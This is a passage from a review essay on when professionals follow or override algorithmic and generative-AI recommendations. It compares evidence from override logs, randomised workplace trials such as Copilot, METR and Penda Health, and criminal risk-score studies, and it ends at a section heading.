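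Overrides were more frequent at the clothing retailer Zara. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analyses its clearance sales, in which software recommended weekly prices for each category of clothes and each country's manager confirmed or changed them. In the winter 2010 sale, which covered 56 countries, managers accepted 61.0% of recommendations where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% where franchisees did. They often cut prices that the software had recommended keeping. The median recommended cut was zero, while the median cut managers made was about 20%. The paper also mentions a consumer electronics company whose experts still overrode an inventory system more than 80% of the time after a year.

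*Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) examines lending by suppliers that let business customers pay for goods later. The suppliers subscribed to a service that used a neural network to score each customer and recommend a credit limit. The amount lent differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average, although a quarter of loans showed almost no difference.

These records fit the ethnographers' picture of professionals who often do something other than what the software recommends. But the three figures can't be used to rank the sectors, because one counts pairs of applicants, one counts prices and one measures a distance. The records also depend on what happens when a manager does nothing. A Zara manager had to confirm each price. At the online retailer Zalando, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, algorithms price most products and managers can override them,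 so a manager who never looked at the prices would be recorded as complying fully.

### When overrides go with worse results

The firms in the hiring study wanted workers who stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training. Hoffman and colleagues reasoned that if recruiters made exceptions only when they knew something useful about an applicant, those who made more exceptions should make better hires.

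Among recruiters at the same location with similar pools of applicants, those who overrode the hiring test more often, by one standard deviation (about ten percentage points), hired people who stayed about 6% less time. The test also lengthened stays by about 25% at locations with an average override rate, but by only about 9% at locations where the rate was one standard deviation above average.

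Nobody assigned recruiters to make more or fewer exceptions, so something else could explain the link. Perhaps some recruiters faced weak green applicants and were right to pass them over. This is hard to check because length of stay is known only for applicants who were hired, a problem called selective labels. But the firm hired some of the passed-over applicants in a later month. The greens among them stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than reds hired ahead of them. These comparisons make it less likely that the exceptions rested on good private information. They are not conclusive, because applicants who were still available and whom the firm eventually wanted may have been better than the rest of those passed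 over.

Job refusals don't seem to explain the result either. It held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where a recruiter was less likely to run out of greens.

The recruiters might also have had a different objective, such as finding people who worked faster even if they left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires. Recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire more productive workers. The estimate was a statistically insignificant drop of 0.11 units an hour, from an average of 8.4.

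This is the best evidence here for the experimenters' claim that people do worse when they trust their own judgment over an algorithm's, but it comes from a narrow setting. The jobs consisted of one repeated task, and recruiters had few chances to learn from their mistakes because they generally did not supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's private impressions may be more useful in skilled work. They cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals added information that CVs and other measures lacked.

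A field experiment can avoid comparing people who chose to override with people who didn't. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran one at a car-parts retailer to measure how the power to override a data-driven tool affected profit (*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*). Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca list it among the studies that link departing from a recommendation to worse outcomes.

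### When people know something that the software doesn't

Costello and colleagues also ran an experiment, and in theirs more discretion helped. Before the experiment, many suppliers needed the scoring service's report to get a loan approved, and their employers limited how far they could depart from it. In November 2018, the researchers randomly gave about half of 428 suppliers a new slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit for each customer. An email and an online seminar encouraged them to use it if they had private information. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of permission and encouragement.

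Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommendations by 18% more than the others did. They moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, but did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, the share of credit that customers failed to repay on time fell by 13% more than it did for suppliers without the slider.

The improvement came almost entirely from customers that were private companies with no social media accounts. Suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it when the customer was listed on a stock exchange or was a private company with an account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. A supplier may know a good deal about an obscure customer from regular orders and conversations. In one recorded comment, a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start,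 which is information no credit model would have had.

When several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment records. These overrides look like mistakes on the measure that the model predicted. But future orders rose by 68% more for suppliers with the slider than for the others, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. The sales figure needs more caution than the payment results, because Costello and colleagues couldn't trace the orders to particular customers, and 68% is surprisingly large for a feature that left total lending unchanged. The payment results also cover only two months, and Costello sat on the scoring service's advisory board.

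Newer research on lending has similar findings. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers added more profit beyond what the AI's recommendations achieved when they used more "soft" information, meaning facts that are hard to enter on a form. Slides on the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, describe a lender that relied on officers alone until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021, then gave officers the final decision again in mid-2023. Another set of slides, *AI-assisted Lending*, gives examples of soft information from the officers' written comments, including family support, referrals and explanations of a lawsuit. In the loan experiment that ASU News reported, officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically.

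College advisers may also draw on information that an algorithm lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined a randomised trial with 1,037 students at Georgia State University. Five specially trained advisers worked with half of the students. Software alerted them to students at academic risk, and the advisers decided what to do. After six years, the programme had raised the graduation rate by 7%. But it also included regular reviews of each student's degree plan, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the software and how much from the advisers.

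Schechtman and colleagues therefore examined the records of 5,269 meetings, in which advisers chose their actions from a list of 20, such as recommending career counselling. Suppose an adviser recommends counselling to only one of two students who look identical in the university's data. If students who receive the recommendation later have different results from similar students who don't, advisers may have noticed something missing from the data. Five kinds of action passed a statistical test of this sort, and the team estimates that two in three of the advisers' actions were plausibly based on such knowledge. In their notes, advisers mentioned money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances.

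This explanation is only plausible, because the same pattern would appear if counselling helped everyone who received it, however the adviser chose them. Schechtman and colleagues show that records alone can't establish which explanation is right. They also had no access to the software's past risk scores, so they couldn't tell when an adviser was departing from its warnings. Of the 11 institutions in the wider trial, Georgia State was the only one where the programme had significant benefits, so it's doubtful that findings about its advisers apply elsewhere.

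The lending results are stronger evidence because Costello and colleagues assigned the slider at random. These results support the ethnographers' view that a professional who departs from a recommendation may be acting on knowledge rather than an aversion to algorithms.

### Habit, workload and responsibility

The Zara managers had good reason to follow the software. A pilot in 2008 had raised revenue from clearance sales by 5.8%, and the managers' pay rose with the revenue they generated. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute many of the overrides to habit. Before the software was introduced, managers cut a price if the stock was selling too slowly to run out by the end of the clearance sale. The software was designed to maximize revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold.

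The records suggest that managers kept using the old rule. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each extra week that the stock would take to sell made an override 2.3% more likely, and each extra price to set made one 6.8% more likely. An override could save a busy manager work later, even if accepting the recommendation was quicker at the time. Under Zara's rules, two categories that reached the same price had to keep the same price for the rest of the sale, so merging them left fewer decisions for the following weeks. This fits the idea that a heavy workload makes people ignore advice that adds to it.

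Unlike the managers of Zara's own shops, franchise managers were slightly more likely to accept the software's recommendations when they had more prices to set, though the evidence for this is weak. The franchise managers worked separately, while the managers of Zara's own shops all made their decisions at its headquarters in Spain, where they could have picked up habits from one another.

Zara then changed what managers saw on the screen. The first change displayed the revenue measure the software was designed to maximise, and had no significant effect on overrides. The second gave managers a reference point for judging whether the revenue figure was good. Together, the two changes raised acceptance among franchise managers by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%, and also increased revenue. Zara did not introduce the changes at random, so the estimate depends on comparing trends between groups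 of managers. Still, managers accepted more recommendations even though neither the method behind the recommendations nor the managers' pay had changed. An experiment that gives participants an unfamiliar task can't detect this kind of resistance, because they have no old routine to protect.

Experience gives workers knowledge as well as habits. In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury studied 154 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. They handled requests for help from colleagues who, for example, couldn't log in, usually by finding the right set of instructions among about 7,000. A new tool listed the most likely sets of instructions and carried out the one the worker chose.

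In a supervised four-hour session, the company gave workers four problems to solve by hand and, in most cases, nearly identical versions of those four to solve with the tool. It randomly varied which method came first. Workers overrode the tool by "releasing" a problem, which meant rejecting all the tool's suggestions and leaving the problem for someone to solve by hand later. The tool's first suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but nobody told the workers this.

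On average, workers solved about as many problems with the tool as without it. Those with moderate experience solved more with it, those with ten or more years did about equally well either way, and those with three years or less did worse. The newest and the most experienced workers both tended to reject correct suggestions, but apparently for different reasons. The problems that new workers released would have taken their peers about nine minutes longer, on average, than the ones they attempted, which suggests that the new workers were stuck. Senior workers released problems no harder than the ones they attempted, and they were more likely than others to solve the problems they did attempt.

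Interviews helped to explain why the senior workers rejected good advice. They trusted their own understanding of how the company's systems were connected, and they felt responsible if a suggested fix brought down an important server. One said, "An inexperienced employee will never think like that." The national security professionals studied by Logg and colleagues also gave advice little weight, but that experiment could not show whether feeling responsible was part of the reason.

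Allen and Choudhury could not assign experience at random, and they describe their analysis of the reasons as exploratory. They also measured performance only by how many problems workers solved. The senior workers' caution may be worth the extra time if it prevents one serious failure a year, but in a four-hour test it could only lower their score.

### What predicts a useful override?

How often people override an algorithm doesn't reliably show whether overriding improves results. In the hiring study, recruiters who made more exceptions did worse, but in the lending experiment, suppliers who gained more discretion did better. The size of an override isn't a reliable indicator either. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite one study in which overrides helped only when they were small and another in which they helped only when they were large.

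Missing information is a better predictor, and it is different from difficulty. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which an algorithm's decisions earned 10.2% more profit than the usual human process and led to 6.8% fewer defaults. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complicated ones. That seems to contradict the finding that suppliers did best with obscure customers. But a complicated loan may only involve more facts to weigh, which software can do well, while an obscure customer leaves the software with few facts to weigh. People probably add more by supplying facts than by combining them. (The car loan experiment compared an algorithm with a human process, so it doesn't directly measure what happens when people adjust an algorithm's advice.)

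Incentives also matter. In the car loan experiment, the algorithm's advantage was larger where employees' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added less profit where such conflicts were greater. But Zara's managers often overrode software designed to raise revenue, even though they earned more when revenue rose. Sensible incentives may stop people from overriding software for personal gain, but they don't correct a mistaken rule of thumb.

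These results suggest that staff are more likely to make useful overrides if they meet the customer, learn facts that the form omits and later find out what happened than if they see nearly the same information as the software and never learn the outcome.

### What the logs miss

Zara's records, like the loan officer's 6% override rate, don't show why people accepted a recommendation. When a manager confirmed a price, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca couldn't tell whether she already had that price in mind, gave up a different one, or confirmed it without thinking. Hiding the recommendation in a random share of cases, as in the Wisconsin bail trial, would have shown how many of the accepted prices managers would have chosen without a recommendation.

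Records of accepted advice can also leave out much of the human work involved. In the IT support experiment, a worker who chose the right instructions still had to check details such as a server's address, because the tool often couldn't fill them in correctly. A log of only the choice of instructions would show that she followed the advice, but not that it would have failed without her corrections.

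People may disagree with a good deal of the advice even when the override rate is low, because some of them can change the recommendation itself. The scoring service's slider changed the credit limit in the report that suppliers used to get loans approved, so an auditor who compared the loan with the report would have found that they matched. The service didn't save the slider's movements, and Costello and colleagues had to infer them from the amounts that suppliers lent. In other systems, staff may be able to adjust the inputs, like the probation officer who picks the mildest answers on a form.

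A log also doesn't record why people reject advice, which an employer needs to know before choosing a remedy. Training might help the new IT workers, while the senior workers may need to see what a fix will do before they run it.

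## What do field experiments with generative AI assistants add?

A field experiment assigns the tool at random, so it can show, at least on average, what the same people would have done without the advice, which an override log can't. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* says that laboratory experiments isolate mechanisms and field experiments capture behaviour in real workplaces. Random assignment among working professionals does some of both. Since 2022, several companies have run such trials with generative AI assistants, which draft text or code instead of giving a score.

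### Access and use

Most of these trials randomly assign access to the tool, but workers then decide whether to use it, since employers can't easily make them. Simply comparing users with non-users would bring back the selection bias that random assignment removes, because the workers who use the tool may be the keenest or the least experienced.

Economists get round this with a short calculation. Suppose access raises average output by 6%, and 40% of the workers with access use the tool. Out of every 100 workers with access, 60 never touch it and should produce what they would have produced anyway. The whole gain comes from the other 40, so the effect per user is

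6% ÷ 0.40 = 15%

This works only if access affects nobody except users and the control group has no access. A training session offered with the licences may break the first condition, because it could help workers who never open the tool. If training alone added 2% to everyone's output, the tool would account for only 4%, and the effect per user would be 10%.

The 6% is the company's gain from handing out licences, and the 15% is the gain among the people who took them up. Neither figure predicts what would happen if the company made the other 60 use the tool, since they may have had good reasons for not using it.

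### Equal access, unequal use

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials tested GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it mainly suggested how to complete the code a developer was typing.

Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers with access to the AI assistant signed up in the first two weeks. Microsoft sent two reminder emails the following February, and take-up reached 42.5% within two weeks. Accenture also offered training and asked managers to encourage their teams, and take-up there levelled off at a little over 60%. Across the three companies, roughly 30% to 40% of developers never tried the assistant, although it worked inside software they already used.

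Developers who adopted Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week (a pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. The estimates by company were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. Accenture also abandoned a second trial after laying off 42% of the participants. Including that trial lowers the overall estimate to 21%.

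Cui and colleagues also estimated the effect without relying only on the random assignment, by comparing changes in output between developers who had adopted Copilot and those who had not. This method put the overall gain at just 6%, lower than the experimental estimate. At Accenture, however, it gave a higher estimate than the experiment did, 53% compared with 18%. Some of this is probably chance, but the results suggest that a company can't predict whether self-selection will make the gain look too large or too small.

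Use varied just as much among office workers. For *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months each between September 2023 and October 2024. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which summarises meetings and emails and drafts text. The median worker with access used it in 39% of weeks. About 10% never used it, and 1.6% used it every week.

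A worker's firm explained about 26% of the variation in use, while the worker's earlier patterns of email, meetings and document work explained about 12%. Online experiments have no equivalent of the firm, so they leave out what seems to be one of the largest influences on use. Dillon and colleagues couldn't observe what the firms did differently. Training and management are plausible explanations, but workers weren't randomly assigned to firms, so the firms may also have employed different kinds of people.

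Access to Copilot cut the time workers spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 11.7. Among workers whom access turned into regular users, meaning that they used Copilot in at least half the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours. That second figure is probably too high. Workers who used Copilot in, say, a third of the weeks count as non-users in this calculation, so any time they saved goes to the regular users' credit. If everyone who ever tried Copilot counts as a user, which is over 90% of those with access, the saving falls to about 1.4 hours. (It would be slightly more after allowing for the few control workers who obtained licences.)

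Cui and colleagues counted a developer as an adopter from the first time she used the tool, even if she later stopped. Their "per user" effect and the 3.6 hours therefore describe very different people, and readers have to check how each trial defined use before comparing effects across trials.

### Help on one task, harm on another

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Cui and colleagues describe it as a laboratory experiment in the field, because the consultants were professionals but worked on set tasks that imitated their jobs. On 18 of these tasks, AI raised productivity by 12% to 25%. Weaker consultants gained 43% and stronger ones 17%, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024).

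But the same tool made the consultants' work worse on other realistic tasks that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) draws the lesson that a tool's value depends both on its average quality and on whether users can find out where it is reliable.

This complicates the case against professionals who ignore their tools. Suppose an assistant improves a consultant's score by 20 points on four tasks out of five and lowers it by 20 on the fifth. She gains an average of 12 points if she uses it every time, and 16 if she doesn't use it on the fifth task. Using the tool less therefore improves her work, provided that she can recognise the fifth task, which the consultants apparently often couldn't do.

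The gains from AI assistance also varied with skill in customer service. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 14%, with larger gains for less experienced agents. The company introduced the assistant in stages and didn't assign it at random, although some papers call the study a field experiment. The result therefore depends on the agents who got the assistant early being comparable with those who got it later.

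*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial from early 2024 with 5,940 agents at the Chinese retailer Alibaba who answered customers' messages about refunds, returns and repairs. At the start of each chat, the assistant drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution, which agents could use, change or ignore. Chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but customers were just as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. The agents therefore seem to have become quicker and more pleasant without solving more problems.

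Among the fifth of agents with the best ratings before the trial, using the assistant lowered ratings, and more of their customers came back. These agents handled several chats at once, and when they used the assistant they spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly. Overreliance is an unlikely explanation, because they followed the assistant's suggestions less than any other group, with adherence of 18% compared with 39% in the weakest fifth. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted routines that already worked well. If so, the best agents had good reason to use it sparingly, and a researcher who saw only their low adherence might have mistaken it for aversion.

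### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Professionals in ethnographies often say whether a tool saves them time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested how far such statements can be trusted. They work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects at $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their project for five years on average.

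Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a reported bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided for each task whether AI was allowed, so every developer worked both with and without it. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Screen recordings show that developers used AI in about 84% of the tasks where they could, so access was a close proxy for use.

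| Who was estimating | Change in time taken when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
| The developers, in advance | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured over 246 tasks | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took the developers about 119 minutes with it, but afterwards they believed it had taken about 80.

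The measured times were also self-reports, since developers recorded how long they had spent on each task. But these are much easier to get right than estimates of how much time AI saved, because developers only have to remember how long a task took, not imagine how long it would have taken without AI. The developers were good at judging which tasks would take long (their forecasts correlated with the actual times at around 0.6) but were wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower.

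The recordings suggest one reason. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted.

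Interviews with these developers would have led researchers to conclude, confidently and wrongly, that the tool saved time. Watching the developers wouldn't have helped much, because an observer can time a task but can't see how long it would have taken without AI. The finding comes from 16 people who knew their projects unusually well, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best, so it doesn't show that people always overrate their tools. But it's a reason to treat what professionals say about time saved as evidence of how they feel about a tool, including when they say it wastes time.

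METR (2026) followed up with a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using agents, which carry out a coding task with little supervision. The ten developers who returned from the first study now took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

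METR doesn't trust these figures, because the experiment had begun to lose its comparison group. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one never finished a task on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from joining. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

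METR concludes that the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, since the missing people and tasks are those where AI helps most. That is likely, but it relies on the developers' own sense of where AI helps, which the first study found to be badly wrong. Developers may also avoid working without AI because it is tedious, even if it is no slower. Their refusals are therefore better evidence about how willing they are to use AI than about how much it speeds them up. These skilled professionals turned down paid work rather than work without AI, whereas the breast radiologists would hardly have noticed if their tools had disappeared.

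### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, treat most patients without a doctor. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) evaluated Penda's assistant, AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its staff co-wrote it.

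In an earlier version of the tool, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in about 60% of visits. The new version checked each patient's record in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opened a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge, but she could then leave her decision unchanged. So for serious problems, Penda had removed the choice of whether to consult the tool, as a judge-advisor experiment does.

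Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. It ran silently for the other half, recording the warnings they would have seen, so the study could measure how often clinicians fixed a problem without a warning. The study covered 39,849 visits from the end of January to mid-April 2025.

At first the warnings had little effect. In 35% to 40% of visits, at least one red signal was unresolved at the end, about the same whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda's managers reviewed the warnings, found most of them sound, and started to promote the tool. They appointed respected colleagues as coaches, praised clinicians who used the tool well, and told each clinician how her share of unresolved red signals compared with her colleagues'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red signal then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40%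 among those without it.

Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, then looked for errors in a sample of the records.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction once promotion began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be chance in the first month but not afterward. The study can't isolate the effect of the promotion, because it wasn't randomly assigned and other things had changed too. During the first month, Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted it to give fewer unhelpful warnings, and clinicians had had time to get used to it. The study does show that the same clinicians, with much the same software, could go from largely disregarding warnings to acting on many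 of them within weeks, so a researcher who visited only in February would have described another neglected tool.

Some of the tool's influence would not be counted as following advice. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that triggered a red signal in the first place fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Clinicians with the tool seem to have learned what triggered red signals and dealt with it beforehand.

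The clinicians may have learned to practice better medicine or just to keep better records. Managers were ranking them on a number they could improve by changing what they typed, and the doctors who counted errors saw only the records. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not significant.

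A larger trial measuring patients' health followed almost immediately, from April to July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the assistant and followed over 9,000 patients for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that even a useful tool would have had little room to reduce them.

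Experts again rated the AI group's notes more highly. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement of the results by the research centre NIHR Birmingham BRC, presents this as better decision-making. The ratings may reflect better decisions, but the experts were judging what clinicians had written down.

The trial also provides a rare measure of reliance in real work. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the warnings fully and 57.3% partially, and disregarded 23.2%. Reliance was 77% or 20%, depending on whether partial compliance counts. The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified, so it evidently took a strict view. Even if every full acceptance and every outright rejection was unjustified, about half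 of the partial responses must have been too. In the panel's view, the clinicians relied too little on good advice, despite the earlier campaign. But the panel had not met the patients, and the clinicians may have had reasons they didn't record.

One of Penda's clinicians told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heart defect she found with the tool's help: "That's something I would have missed on any other day." She may well be right, but she is judging what would have happened without the tool, and the software developers got the same kind of judgment wrong.

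### What a rise in output says about reliance

Companies usually run these trials to find out whether a tool is worth buying, so most of them measure output. That leaves much of the dispute between experimenters and ethnographers open. Suppose two companies each find that access raises output by 6%. In one, 40% of the staff use the tool and gain 15% each. In the other, everyone uses it and gains 6%. Despite the identical results, an ethnographer would describe the first company as full of people who ignore the tool and the second as full of people who depend on it.

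Output can also rise without anyone following a particular piece of advice. Alibaba's agents replied faster in the later stages of a chat, when the assistant had stopped making suggestions. People can also rely on a tool without producing more, as METR's developers did in early 2025. They accepted a good part of what the AI wrote, but rewrote so much of it that the share they accepted is only a rough measure of the AI's influence.

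The trials support the ethnographers on one point, since use varied widely among people with the same access. They give less support to the idea that professionals resist tools by nature. Use increased greatly after reminder emails at Microsoft and coaching at Penda, which would be surprising if the staff had been firmly opposed.

### Volunteer firms, short trials and hidden use of AI

The organisations in these trials wanted to take part. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the 66 firms that tested its office assistant, and the firms then recruited the workers. Firms less interested in the product would probably have used it less. Penda had been developing decision software for years before its study, and few other clinics could track and coach individual clinicians as well.

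Microsoft, Alibaba and OpenAI also each helped to study one of their own products. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but a company can still choose flattering outcomes or leave an unwelcome trial unpublished. To their credit, Cui and colleagues reported the abandoned Accenture trial, which pointed towards a loss.

A trial's length can bias its results in either direction. Weekly use of Microsoft 365 Copilot peaked at 55% when workers first got it and settled at around 37% in the last two months, so a trial of a few weeks would have made it look more popular than it was. At Penda, a one-month trial would have made the assistant look almost useless.

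Control groups are also getting harder to maintain. Microsoft ended its developer trial early because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for access. In the office trial, workers without a licence could still use ChatGPT, and workers who use chatbots without approval may not admit it. Penda's second trial began four days after the first study ended, so its control group may have included clinicians who had already learned from the tool.

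Hidden use in the control group lowers the estimated effect per user. In the earlier example, access raised output by 6% and 40% of workers with access used the tool. If 10% of the control group were secretly using an equivalent tool, access would have raised use by only 30 percentage points, and the effect per user would be 6% ÷ 0.30, or 20%. A company that didn't know about the secret users would divide by 0.40 and report 15%.

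The results also go out of date at different rates. GitHub Copilot in 2022 completed lines of code, and the Kenyan trial published in June 2026 tested GPT-4o, which was already behind the best available models when the trial ran. Estimates of speed probably go out of date fastest. Between early and late 2025, the estimate for METR's ten returning developers went from a slowdown to a probable speedup, although the second figure is unreliable. Estimates of quality may last longer. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experiment with set professional tasks, newer models produced better work on their own, but people using them did not produce better work than people using older models. The paper suggests that people stop improving work once it seems good enough. If that also happens outside the experiment, a better model will save its users time without making their work much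 better.

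## Do the methods still disagree when they study the same tool?

In most comparisons between laboratory and workplace studies, the task and the tool differ as well as the method. Criminal risk scores allow a closer comparison, because researchers have studied them with online experiments, court records, a randomised trial and interviews. Most of these scores add up points for facts such as age and previous convictions to rank defendants by their risk of reoffending or missing a court date.

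The studies are still not perfectly matched. Virginia introduced its score in 2002 and Pennsylvania in 2020. Some instruments recommend a decision, while the ones in the online experiments gave only a percentage. Differences in the findings may therefore come from the instrument, the court or the year as well as the method, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Lay people with a risk score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) gave 554 online participants short profiles of 25 real defendants each. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant would be arrested again or miss court if released before trial. One group also saw a machine-learning model's estimate. Pay depended partly on accuracy, which the researchers could check because courts had released all these defendants.

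Comparing people who see the score with people who don't gives a form of weight of advice that needs no first estimate. If people without the score put a defendant's risk at 40% on average, the score is 60%, and people who see it say 52%, its influence is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. The average influence in the study was 0.61. The score made participants' estimates more accurate, but only 24% of those who saw it did better than the model alone.

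A second experiment, which Green and Chen describe in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested different ways of presenting the score to 1,156 participants. Some made an estimate before seeing the score and could then revise their estimate, as in a judge-advisor experiment. Even their first estimates were more accurate than those of people who never saw a score, apparently because they had learned what to look for from earlier defendants' scores. Comparing first and revised estimates can therefore miss part of a tool's influence, because the first estimates are no longer independent of the tool.

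Another group estimated the risk for each defendant and then immediately learned what that defendant had done. This group did worse than people who saw the score without this feedback. The feedback showed only whether each defendant had broken the rules, and many participants responded by giving more estimates of 0% or 100%. Quick feedback helped the insulin patients see the value of their algorithm, but it seems to have misled people who had to estimate a probability.

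The third experiment is the most useful here because it measured estimates and decisions separately. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) had some participants estimate defendants' risk and others decide whether to detain them. They separated the tasks because estimating risk might make someone think harder about it when deciding. The score lowered the average risk estimate from 40.6% to 38.9% and the detention rate from 44.5% to 42.1%.

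Many individual cases don't fit those averages, even though the averages look consistent. Among the defendants whose estimated risk fell when people saw the score, only 59% became less likely to be detained. Green and Chen found that the score also made people more sensitive to risk. It lowered the chance of detention by about 6 percentage points for a defendant whose risk people estimated at 30%, and raised it by about 9 points for one at 60%.

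In a parallel task about government home-improvement loans, seeing the score cut participants' average estimate of an applicant's risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, but it barely changed their decisions. They refused 23.1% of applications with the score and 22.1% without it.

These experiments also give evidence on whether people know how much advice influences them. In the 2019 study of 554 people, participants could tell roughly how strongly the score had affected their estimates. In the 2021 study, people who saw the score gave more weight to risk when deciding, but expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. People may notice when a score changes their estimate but not when it changes their priorities.

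### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's score covers people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the state's guidelines would otherwise recommend jail or prison. If the score is low, the judge's cover sheet has a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative might be probation, or a short jail term instead of prison.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation clearly changed sentences, but fewer than half of all the defendants recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one.

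Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones before and after the score was introduced. They found no net change in incarceration or sentence length for nonviolent offenders, but sentences became shorter for defendants with low scores and longer for those with high scores. They also found no robust evidence that crime fell, as it should have if the score had helped courts lock up the people most likely to reoffend. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again report no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

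Part of the reason is that judges were systematically lenient to young defendants, who tend to get high risk scores because youth strongly predicts reoffending. If judges had always followed the recommendations, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, but it rose by only 4. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. The judges could have believed every score and still departed from the recommendations, because they cared about blame as well as risk.

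"Judges" here also stands for the lawyers who negotiate pleas. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the score is available while the prosecution and defence negotiate. A judge could truthfully say that she never looks at the score, while approving sentences that it had already influenced.

### A randomised trial with one judge

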